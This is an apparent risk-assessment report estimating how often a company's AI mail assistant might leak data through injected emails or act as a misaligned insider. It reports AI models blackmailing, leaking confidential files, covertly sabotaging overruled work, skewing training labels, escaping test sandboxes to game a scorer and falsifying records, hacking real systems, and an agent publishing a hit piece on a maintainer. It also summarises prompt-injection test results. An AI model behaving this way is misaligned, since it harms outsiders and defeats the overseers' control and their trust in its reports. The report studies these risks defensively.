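| Evidence since deployment | Leaks a year if the team notices every leak | Leaks a year if it notices 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One year, no detected leaks | 1 / 6 = 0.167 | 1 / 5.3 = 0.189 |
| Five years, no detected leaks | 1 / 10 = 0.1 | 1 / 6.5 = 0.154 |
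| One year, one detected leak | 2 / 6 = 0.333 | 2 / 5.3 = 0.377 |

One leak changes the estimate much more than a year without one does, but a company that has just had its first leak should still expect about three years to pass before the next.

The updated estimate also depends on the prior. This one gives only a 5% chance of more than 0.6 leaks a year, while the team's earlier 90% range went up to 2. That wider range has an average of about 0.53 leaks a year. A year with no detected leaks would lower the average to about 0.24 with full detection, or 0.35 with 30% detection, because it is good evidence against the highest rates. The team should choose its prior before the year begins, so that nobody can pick one to get the answer they want.

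A team can't estimate its chance of detecting a leak from incident counts alone. Six detected leaks in a century could mean 0.06 leaks a year and perfect detection, or 0.2 a year and 30% detection. The team has to measure detection separately, for example by staging leaks of made-up customer records and counting how many its staff or alarms catch. If they caught 9 of 30, the estimate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 49%. Real leaks may be harder to notice than staged ones, since the team can stage only the kinds it has thought of.

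Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long.

### What a clean test shows

Some risk also remains when every attack in a test fails. If each attack has a chance p of success, n independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. That probability drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the success rate, an approximation called the rule of three.

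| Tests without a success | Upper bound on the success rate | Leaks a year at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.03 |

The last column uses the team's other figures, 40 attempts a year and a filter that misses 25% of them. A hundred clean tests give the team little reason to lower its estimate, because a model that obeyed 2% of hostile emails would still pass all 100 about 13% of the time. A thousand clean tests would rule out a 2% rate for the kind of attack tested. Neither bound is a new best estimate, and *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) cautions against treating zero observed failures as a failure rate of zero.

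The rule assumes independent tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction for tests built from templates. If the 1,000 emails were 40 templates with 25 variations each, even a weak correlation of 0.1 within each template would make them about as informative as 294 independent tests, and the bound would rise from 0.3% to roughly 1%.

More importantly, the bound covers only attacks like those in the test. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. Prompt injections with fixed text succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise the text and try up to 64 times, success rose to between 31% and 95%. The fixed injections also made GPT-5.5 look safer than Sonnet 5 (0.49% against 2.05%), but revised attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 about twice as often (65% against 31%).

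A public challenge came closer to the mail assistant's situation. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an email agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and held a planted secret. In three days, 1,600 people sent it 4,000 emails, and no one extracted the secret. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate of 0.075% per email, or about 0.19% if each sender counts as one trial.

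Those figures make the mail assistant look safer than it is. Most senders tried a single message instead of building up a conversation. The agent also began to skip emails that looked like attacks, and after about 500 emails it noted in its memory that this was probably a security exercise. The mail assistant would receive one hostile email among thousands of ordinary ones, with no such warning. The challenge later reached 6,000 attempts without a leak, which Willison (2026) took as a sign that developers' training against injection is working. He still advised against deploying any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

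### Evidence from logs, decoys and red teams

Blocked attempts are more common than leaks, so they provide evidence sooner. The team estimates that the model follows the instructions in 0.8 hostile emails a year and that the outgoing-mail filter blocks three quarters of the resulting messages, or 0.6 a year. There is therefore about a 45% chance that the filter will block at least one message in the first year. If it blocked five, the team's estimate would almost certainly be too low, unless all five came from one attack. A filter that misses a quarter of such messages would also have let one or two through, so the team should look for them.

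An empty filter log may mean that there were no attacks or that the filter failed to recognize them. A better filter would block more messages and reduce leaks, but the increase in blocked messages could be mistaken for a rise in attacks. To distinguish these cases, the team can check logs of prompts and context. Microsoft recommends keeping these logs and recording when untrusted data has influenced an output.

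Decoy data can reveal leaks that don't appear in any log. The team could add invented customers with email addresses that nobody else knows, so that any message to one of those addresses would show that data had leaked. Decoys work best for detecting large leaks. If one record in 1,000 were a decoy, a leak of the whole list would include some, a leak of 400 records would include at least one about a third of the time, and a leak of a single record almost never would. Even when a leak includes a decoy, the team won't detect it unless someone uses the decoy's address. A decoy also can't show whether an outsider, an employee or a mistake caused the leak.

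The team's own red-team exercises can test attacks that have not yet appeared in the logs. A success shows only that an attack can work. A failure is weaker evidence of security than it seems if the testers would also have failed against a weak system. Kaur recommends checking for this with a positive control, which could be a copy of the assistant running on a model known to be easy to fool. Suppose the red team beats weak systems 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. One failed campaign cuts the odds that the assistant is weak by a factor of nine. If the team instead beats strong systems 85% of the time, a failure cuts the odds by only a third.

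Kaur also warns against counting each message in such a campaign as a separate trial. A tester who sends a hundred emails, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial, so the rule of three doesn't give a 3% bound.

### Evidence from other companies and suppliers

An incident at another organization should change a team's estimate only for the threat it involved. The consulting firm Milliman reports that in February 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform, and took 46.5 million chat messages. It got in by SQL injection, an old attack on databases, through 22 access points that required no login. This gives the mail assistant's team a reason to check its own access points, but it isn't evidence of how often a model obeys a hostile email.

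Public reports provide a rough check on the estimate. If 1,000 companies ran assistants like this one and each had 0.2 leaks a year, there would be 200 leaks a year in total. Far fewer thefts by injection are confirmed. Even allowing for under-reporting and for companies that limit their assistants more, the gap is another sign that 40 attempts a year is too high.

Suppliers' reports are most useful for comparing versions on the same test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports results that OpenAI added to a system card in August. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into a chat, but on 3.77% of attacks hidden in material that an agent processed. Only the second figure applies to attacks hidden in email, and a reader who saw just the first would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 75.

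Some suppliers publish much less than others. A VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic reported injection tests in four settings for Claude Opus 4.8 and, for some of them, showed how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. A missing result doesn't show whether a model is vulnerable, so a team that rents a model without published results has to rely on its own tests.

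### Changes that void an estimate

All this evidence describes the assistant as it was when the team collected it. Some later changes invalidate part of the estimate, no matter how many years have passed without an incident.

| Change | What to estimate again | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | How often the model obeys; how often it makes mistakes | The new model may respond differently to the same email |
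| New tool, such as web browsing | Number of attempts; how often controls fail | Web pages bring in hostile text, and web requests avoid the mail filter |
| Wider permissions | Loss per event; employee misuse | The same attack reaches more data |
| Longer memory | Number of attempts; chance of detection | One email could affect many later sessions, long after it arrived |

A team that estimated the factors separately can keep its estimates for those that haven't changed, while a team that recorded only "0.2 leaks a year" would have to start again. A new model, for example, doesn't alter how many hostile emails arrive.

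These changes are easy to miss. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, call the resulting gap between a system and its threat model "the real enemy". Their remedy is a tool that reads each proposed code change and lists only the threats that the change adds. The tool would catch a new email function but miss a supplier replacing the model, because that doesn't change the company's code.

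Upgrading to a better model can make an agent less secure. Zang, an engineer at the AI testing company Promptfoo, reports that injections against one customer's agent succeeded 6% of the time on GPT-4o and 29% after an upgrade to GPT-4.1, which followed instructions more literally. The same proportional increase would take the mail assistant from 0.2 leaks a year to about 1.

Those models are old and Promptfoo has an interest in selling tests, but newer research also finds no steady improvement. In *INFUSE* (2026), injections compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) appears to be a fuller report on the contest NIST described. It concludes that resistance depended more on a model's family and training than on its capability.

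The average can also stay the same while individual results change. Suppose the old model obeyed 10 of 500 test emails and the new one also obeys 10, but the old model resisted 8 of those. The attack success rate is 2% both times, yet the outcome changed for 16 emails, or 3.2%. *RADE* (2026) proposes tracking this share after every update, using a fixed set of tests alongside a fresh one. The team could use the 8 new failures to decide which kinds of attack to investigate.

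Small changes in the average take many tests to detect. The team would need about 900 independent tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 2% to 4%. It could detect a jump like the one Zang reports with a few dozen.

### How often companies are supposed to retest

By 2026, guidance on retesting had become fairly specific. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests quarterly tests for high-risk agents and twice-yearly tests for others, plus extra tests after a model upgrade or a new tool connection. Each round should repeat the original attacks and add new ones. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming* recommends automated scans at every deployment and regular human-led exercises. The certification body HITRUST calls for assessments at least once a year and before a new model goes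 into use.

Outside auditors have adopted a similar schedule. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, describes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Certificates under the standard last a year, with retests every quarter. These documents describe what companies should do, but there is little evidence of how many do it.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which the company suspends the agent when the supplier releases a new version and restores it only after it passes validation again. Suspending an assistant that 2,000 people use every day would disrupt their work, and staff might turn to tools the company doesn't control. If the supplier lets customers stay on the old version for a few weeks, the company can test the new one first. If not, the company could suspend only the assistant's ability to send mail outside the company, which would remove most of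 the danger and keep much of the benefit. Quarterly tests alone aren't enough, because a bad update could run for almost three months before anyone tested it.

### Training and scoring the people who estimate

Test results still leave some figures to judgment, and companies often trust whoever has the most experience. In *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2014) found no significant correlation between calibration and either experience or self-rated expertise across four cybersecurity surveys with 271 participants. Agreement with other experts did correlate with calibration, at 0.41 on average, which makes it a useful but far from reliable indicator.

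Feedback seems to matter more for calibration than years in the job. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) reviews research in which experts were well calibrated only if they received consistent, detailed information about their errors. Expert bridge players, for instance, see their results after every hand.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* shows how bad untrained judgment can be. When national security officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Officials who first spent two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence did better, with an average Brier score of 0.274 against 0.291 for the rest. Answering "50%" to every question would have scored better still, at 0.250.

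Almost all of the gain came from expressing less certainty, but applying that lesson to rare events can be harmful. The study advises officials to treat an unlikely outcome as closer to 40% than to 10%. This may suit questions about world politics, but a team that followed it would expect a one-in-200-year leak every two or three years.

Longer training can also make estimates more accurate. Goldenson and Stoddard (2013), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Expert Judgment*, ran sessions of up to three hours for groups of at most 15 people. Participants gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer, saw the answers immediately, discussed their errors and tried again. The advice included thinking first about why an answer might be wrong. Participants became better at recognizing their own uncertainty. When they also received data about similar software projects, their answers became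 more accurate and their ranges narrower.

The participants were students, staff and professionals estimating facts about software, so the results may not fully apply to security. It is also unclear how long the effects of training last, as *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021) points out. An hour's practice before each quarterly review would be an easy precaution.

A company can score its experts' estimates and give more weight to the experts who score higher. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) describes a method in which security experts estimate quantities that are already known, such as the number of new types of ransomware that appeared in the past year. Each expert gives a range and a middle value, and the scores for these answers become weights that add up to 1. For the mail assistant, questions about past red-team results would be closer to the judgments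 the team needs.

### When incidents are too few to score

Arguably, none of this tests the most important estimate, the leak rate, because at 0.2 leaks a year the company would expect only two leaks in a decade. Jackson and colleagues found the same difficulty across the field and call calibration against real outcomes a key unresolved challenge.

The best reply is to score the steps that lead to a leak. Each of the team's figures implies forecasts that it can check within a year:

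| Forecast | Figure behind it | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of the next 200 test emails succeed | The model obeys 2% | 76% |
| Staff or alarms notice at least 3 of 10 staged leaks | Detection is 30% | 62% |
| The filter blocks at least one message with customer records this year | 0.6 blocked a year | 45% |
| The assistant makes at least one costly mistake this year | 1.5 mistakes a year | 78% |

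If the team repeated the first two forecasts every quarter and wrote similar ones for its other systems, it would have dozens to score within a year. *Experiences from Using Indicators to Validate Expert Judgments in Security Risk Analysis* (2012) describes an earlier case in which analysts checked experts' likelihood estimates against measurable indicators. The people who write the test emails shouldn't also make the forecasts, because they can influence the result.

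Researchers have scored language models' predictions in the same way. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of simulated experts predicted how often AI agents would succeed on hacking tests, after seeing results for other agents or tasks. The predictions from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average. But predicting a missing test result from similar results is much easier than forecasting attacks on one company, so these findings don't justify letting a model set the estimate.

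A panel of models may also understate disagreement. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) compared models with security staff in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* and found that the models' answers varied too little and clustered around the middle. The models were mostly older, and one part of the study had only six human experts, but the risk is serious for a team that uses the spread of its members' estimates to judge how uncertain it is. A model could still be one more forecaster, with its own score.

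A team could predict its red team's results perfectly and still be wrong about how many real attackers will write to the company, how skilled they will be, how much a large leak would cost, or whether attacks succeed together. Scoring the steps doesn't test these estimates, so the team should keep the ranges for them wide even when its forecasts score well.

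## Evidence that a deployed model could act as a misaligned insider

The mail assistant's team now has a frequency and an average loss for three of its four threats. The fourth is a misaligned action, in which the assistant does harm while pursuing unintended aims. The company has had no such events of its own, so its estimate must rely on laboratory simulations and a few incidents at other organizations.

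### Whether a model can be an insider

Insider risk is the chance that someone or something with authorized access does harm, whether on purpose or not. Official definitions were written for human insiders, but they don't require bad intentions. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) points out that the US National Insider Threat Task Force counts harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", and that the cybersecurity agency CISA includes carelessness and mistakes. A company can therefore treat a model as an insider without deciding whether it has intentions. The mail assistant qualifies because it has authorized access to 2,000 mailboxes and could do harm with that access.

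This definition is so broad that a single line for "insider risk" in the team's register would count some incidents twice. An assistant that sends a contract to the wrong person is an unwitting insider, and so is one that obeys an injected email, but the team has already counted both. For the fourth threat, it needs to count only cases where the assistant takes a seriously harmful step that its instructions don't allow and nobody requested, and where the record shows more than a mistake. This is close to what NIST and its partner agencies call a control incident.

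The AI safety lab Apollo Research published the memo by Pistillo and colleagues in June 2026, for US government agencies and their contractors. These organizations now give models access that they once reserved for vetted staff. For example, the War Department's GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users, and agents that staff build there may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. In tests, models have leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this access and capability make the risk from a model "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from a human insider. Yet most insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programs that vet and monitor employees may not cover models. Pistillo and colleagues add that this gap may make the risk from models even higher.

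The memo shows convincingly that the rules have a gap and that a leaked file does the same damage whoever sent it. It doesn't establish how often models would leak one. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models that misbehave in adversarial tests may not do so once deployed, but they argue that the possibility alone merits preparation in high-stakes settings. That is a reasonable rule for a classified network, but a company deciding between this threat and three others also needs to estimate how likely it is.

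Models differ from employees as insider threats. Dishonest employees mostly act separately, whereas one model serves all 2,000 staff. Employers also have decades of experience with dishonest employees, and much less with misaligned models. However, a supplier can test a model with the same temptation a thousand times before selling it, which no employer can do with a job applicant.

### The 2025 simulations

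In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 models in a setting much like the worked example. Each model played an email agent that could read all of a fictional company's mail and send messages without approval. In one scenario, the agent learned that an executive planned to replace it that day and that he was having an affair. In another, a competitor asked it for confidential blueprints.

When the agent faced replacement and also had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96% of 100 runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. In the blueprint scenario, a goal conflict alone was enough for every model to leak documents, at rates from 4% to 100%. When Opus 4 faced both replacement and a goal conflict, it leaked the blueprints in 96% of runs, and still did so in 75% when its instructions explicitly forbade disclosing confidential information.

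Suppliers have long since replaced these models, and Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its blackmail tests. The most durable finding comes from the control runs, in which the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals. Misbehavior then disappeared except in one run, in which Llama 4 Maverick leaked confidential information.

Nearly all of the mail assistant's 5 million requests a year would resemble the control runs, since an employee who wants a meeting moved isn't threatening the assistant or its goals. The assistant could still plausibly face the pressures in the study, because it reads the whole company's mail and could come across news of its own replacement whenever the IT department discusses a new supplier. But it would rarely have to choose between doing harm and failing, as the model did in the study, where the researchers deliberately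 closed off the harmless options.

### The 2026 follow-up

A year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested newer models in simulated jobs. In the scenario with the most striking result, a research agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and its team has overruled it. As that agent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorization in 19 of 20 runs, telling the team in eight and acting covertly in the other 11.

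The table gives the main results from three scenarios. Each model had 20 runs per scenario, and another model graded them.

| Scenario | Behavior counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Team overrules a research agent | Secretly changing the work | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 11 of 20 runs; Kimi K2.6: 1 of 20; ten other models: 0 of 200 |
| Team overrules a research agent | Overriding the team openly | 88 of 240 runs, with at least two for every model |
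| Founder hides a payment from investors | Altering company records at the founder's request | From 0 of 20 (two models) to 20 of 20 (DeepSeek V4) |
| AI company overstates a safety result | Sending confidential information outside the company | 9 of 260 runs; at most 3 of 20 for any model |

If the mail assistant altered records because an employee asked it to, that would be employee misuse, which already has its own estimate. If it held back an email and said so, that would be a nuisance, but the company could send the email itself. The last row is the closest match for a damaging misaligned action. In that scenario, an agent with access to internal messages finds what looks like misconduct and reports it to management, but management doesn't act. Across all the models, the agent then sent confidential information out in about 3.5% of runs.

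That count leaves out indirect routes. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried and failed to contact outsiders, then gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a public question. Lynch and colleagues could not reliably score such coaching automatically, so they give no rate for it.

Another of their experiments isolates the cause better. Models graded transcripts in which a different model had refused an instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the researchers told Claude Mythos Preview that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, it gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When they reversed the stated consequence, the error rate fell to 16.7%. The transcripts were the same both times, so this is good evidence that a preference about the outcome affected the labels. However, the researchers had picked refusals that Claude models tend to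 regard as right, and a stricter definition of the label cut the 85.6% to 6.7%. The mail assistant might slant a summary of a complaint in a similar way, which would be hard to notice but would rarely cost millions.

### Why the simulated rates are not base rates

Lynch and colleagues revised their scenarios until they found failures, so their results don't give a base rate, which is how often something happens across all ordinary cases. If a researcher wrote 200 scenarios and a model misbehaved in half the runs of one scenario and never in the others, the published case study would show a rate of 50%, while the average over all 200 would be 0.25%. Neither figure would apply to a company whose mail contained a different mix of situations.

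The search also distorts comparisons between models. Lynch and colleagues developed the sabotage scenario largely against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so other models may have done well partly because nobody had searched as hard for a version that would lead them to sabotage.

Twenty runs per model is a small sample even for the scenario tested. Gemini intervened covertly in 11 of its 20 runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 74%. A model with no covert interventions in 20 runs could still have a rate of up to 14%. Pooling the 200 runs in which ten models made no covert interventions lowers that limit to 1.5%, but only for the average of the ten, so the one model a company uses could have a higher rate.

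Some models also raised the possibility that they were being tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could bias the results in either direction. In the 2025 study, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether its situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test, which suggests that tests underestimate misbehavior. In 2026, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible test most often and also committed the most sabotage. It acted covertly in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a test and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't, a difference too small to be meaningful.

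What a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behavior. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate in the old scenario rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signals of evaluation awareness. A model can therefore behave well in a test partly because it recognizes the test.

Even a perfect simulation would include far too few runs to settle the question. One event in 20 years, at 5 million requests a year, is one event per 100 million requests. By the rule of three, the team would need 300 million clean runs of ordinary work to rule out a higher rate.

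### The break-in at Hugging Face

Real incidents avoid the problem of artificial scenarios, though the largest one also began in a test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. They were supposed to stay on isolated machines without internet access. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week after it happened.

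OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, not to steal an answer key.

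Many of the agents had tasks that may have been unsolvable. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were from that group. Most of the agents had already cheated to get the answer the scorer would accept. They kept going because they expected a further check on how they had got it, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include one, and the attack did not improve their scores.

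This was misalignment by the usual definition, since OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill and the agents pursued a passing score at a third party's expense. It was also a containment failure. Before joining the attack, many agents wrote that it was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. But the records don't show a wish to harm Hugging Face. One of the company's investigators told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the METR investigation, writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained falsified records. The falsifications were small trials, apparently intended for the scorer.

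METR's account has limits. Its researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous transcripts, though they describe those agents as often unreliable. They also could not run the main model themselves, which was an internal model that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which outside customers can use, accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it, so a company should not expect copies of a model to fail independently. OpenAI later tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. OpenAI benefits from that result, and it covers only one kind of behavior in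 one company's product, but it is one of the few measurements of how much a laboratory setting may exaggerate the risk.

### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on July 30, 2026, reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations in six of those runs. The instructions said the test machines had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

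The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 noted in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, while writing that everything around it was simulated. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic initially judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to misalignment.

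By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, and its fuller assessment found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points within the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concedes that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

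The official cause of the three incidents changed between July and September, though little about the incidents themselves had. A team that counts incidents by cause should expect such revisions and record what a model did separately from any explanation of why.

The first search had also missed some transcripts, including those of a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds for signs of internet access and found nothing else as serious. The rate was therefore seven runs in 481 million, or one in 69 million. If each of the mail assistant's requests carried the same risk, it would have an event about every 14 years, or 0.07 a year.

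That figure is of little use as an estimate. All seven runs came from tests in which the model was told to attack something and the usual safeguards against hacking were left out, so the rate for office work should be much lower. But the scan checked only for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a model that misbehaved inside a sealed environment. Many of the transcripts also probably gave the model no opportunity to harm anyone, whereas the assistant handles real customers' data all day.

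McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the incidents were mainly a failure of containment. The models got in through weak passwords and other ordinary flaws, and the controls that stop human attackers would have stopped them. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But the open connection that let Opus 4.7 reach a real company doesn't explain why the model continued after identifying the company. A model can also act without authorization when there is no setup error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions there too. The mail assistant's outside connection is also deliberate, because the company wants it to email outsiders.

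Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out an attack. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The 30% figure is hard to interpret because the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

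The law firm Lowenstein Sandler sensibly argues that the summer's two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry, but that the risk to companies that deploy agents is no longer hypothetical. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

A smaller incident happened outside any laboratory in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting tool. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) reports that the project requires a human who understands any new code it accepts, so Shambaugh rejected a contribution from MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw. Willison (2026) noted on February 12 that the agent had responded with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh.

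The agent's anonymous operator came forward within days and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh published the operator's account in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it in advance, and described supervising the agent in replies of five to ten words, but nobody can verify this. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote the post while posing as an agent. Although he was the target, he gives evidence both for and against the explanation he prefers.

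If the agent did act alone, its configuration explains much of what it did. Its personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. An agent that took this literally might well treat a rejection as a fight. But the file also had an instruction, in cruder words, not to be obnoxious, so literal obedience can't be the whole explanation. The agent may have edited the file itself, and the operator didn't know when some lines had appeared.

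The case shows that an agent doing harmless work can act against an outsider even when nobody has made an elaborate attempt to provoke it. It doesn't establish how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar agents had their work rejected that month and did not retaliate.

### How closely these events resemble an office assistant

The mail assistant shares some conditions with each event.

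| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | OpenClaw agent | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Attack a test target | Attack a test target | Improve public software | Handle mail and records |
| Supplier's usual safeguards | Reduced | Off for hacking | Unknown | On |
| Access to outsiders | Agents broke out | Setup error | Operator allowed it | Company allows it |
| Length of activity | Up to several days | 10 to 34 hours per run | 59 hours | One request at a time |

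The two sets of test incidents are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would misbehave. Their agents had instructions to break into something, and many hours to grow more reckless. The mail assistant can't run programs, so it couldn't carry out either attack. But it could respond to an impossible task as those agents did. Employees will regularly ask it for a contract that doesn't exist or a record it can't find, and it has to give up at some point rather than search places it shouldn't.

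The OpenClaw agent is a better match for the mail assistant because it did everyday work, was allowed to publish and had almost no supervision. In its first design, the mail assistant can also write to outsiders unsupervised. But a company is unlikely to tell its assistant that it is a god, as the OpenClaw agent was told, and an insulting email to one customer would do far less damage than a leak of the customer list.

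### A defensible range

For the mail assistant, a careful estimator could defend a range of 0.001 to 0.05 misaligned actions a year, or between one in 1,000 years and one in 20. The figures are invented, like the rest of the example, but the team can give reasons for them by multiplying two quantities:

```
events a year = serious conflicts a year × chance of a harmful act in each

high:   1 a year             × 5%  =  0.05
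low:    1 every ten years    × 1%  =  0.001
```

A serious conflict is a situation about as provocative as those in the simulations. For example, the assistant might find signs of fraud while preparing a reply for the person responsible, after earlier warnings had no effect. Evidence of misconduct is probably not rare in 2,000 mailboxes, but it creates a serious conflict only if the assistant opens it during a request and has no easy way to object or decline. One such conflict a year is therefore a generous estimate.

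The 5% upper limit is slightly above the 3.5% of simulated runs in which models sent confidential information outside. It would be too low for a model that behaved at work as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the sabotage scenario. A company that rents a model with such a record should raise the limit until it has its own test results. For most models, 5% is probably too high, since researchers built the scenarios to provoke failures and not every disclosure would cause a major loss.

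OpenAI's hundredfold reduction partly supports the lower limit. Dividing 0.05 events a year by 100 gives 0.0005, but the team sets the limit at 0.001 because OpenAI measured a different behavior and the mail assistant's supplier may have weaker safeguards.

The public record fits the lower half of the range better. If 1,000 companies ran similar assistants, they would have 50 events a year at the upper limit and one at the lower. None of the incidents described here involved an ordinary company's assistant causing a multimillion-dollar loss on its own initiative. That isn't enough reason to discard the upper half, because a company whose customer list leaked would probably suspect an attacker or an employee first, and might never learn that its assistant was responsible.

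The team estimates the loss at $5 million per event, compared with an average of $800,000 for an injected leak. The estimate is higher partly because the team counts only serious acts as misaligned actions. It starts from the $3 million leak that the team costed earlier and adds $2 million for the cleanup. The company can handle an injected email by deleting the message and fixing the filter, but after a misaligned action it could no longer assume that the assistant's earlier work was sound. It would have to review months of sent mail and edited records and move 2,000 people to another system. IBM's average for a data breach is close, at $4.99 million, but it covers different events and so doesn't confirm the estimate.

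At that loss, the range of frequencies gives an expected cost of $5,000 to $250,000 a year.

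## Whether the insider assumption changes what a team should do first

Misaligned action could cost $5,000 to $250,000 a year, so it could be the least or most costly of the mail assistant's four threats. The table shows how often it would have to happen, at $5 million per event, to cost more than each of the other three.

| Threat | Expected annual loss | Misaligned action costs more if it happens more than |
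|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration by injected email | $160,000 | 0.032 times a year (once in 31 years) |
| Employee misuse | $100,000 | 0.02 times a year (once in 50 years) |
| Mistaken action | $60,000 | 0.012 times a year (once in 83 years) |

All three break-even frequencies fall inside the team's range of 0.001 to 0.05 events a year. If the team is 90% sure of that range and assumes the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve, misaligned action has about a two-in-three chance of ranking last and a one-in-ten chance of ranking first. Its average cost would be about $72,000 a year.

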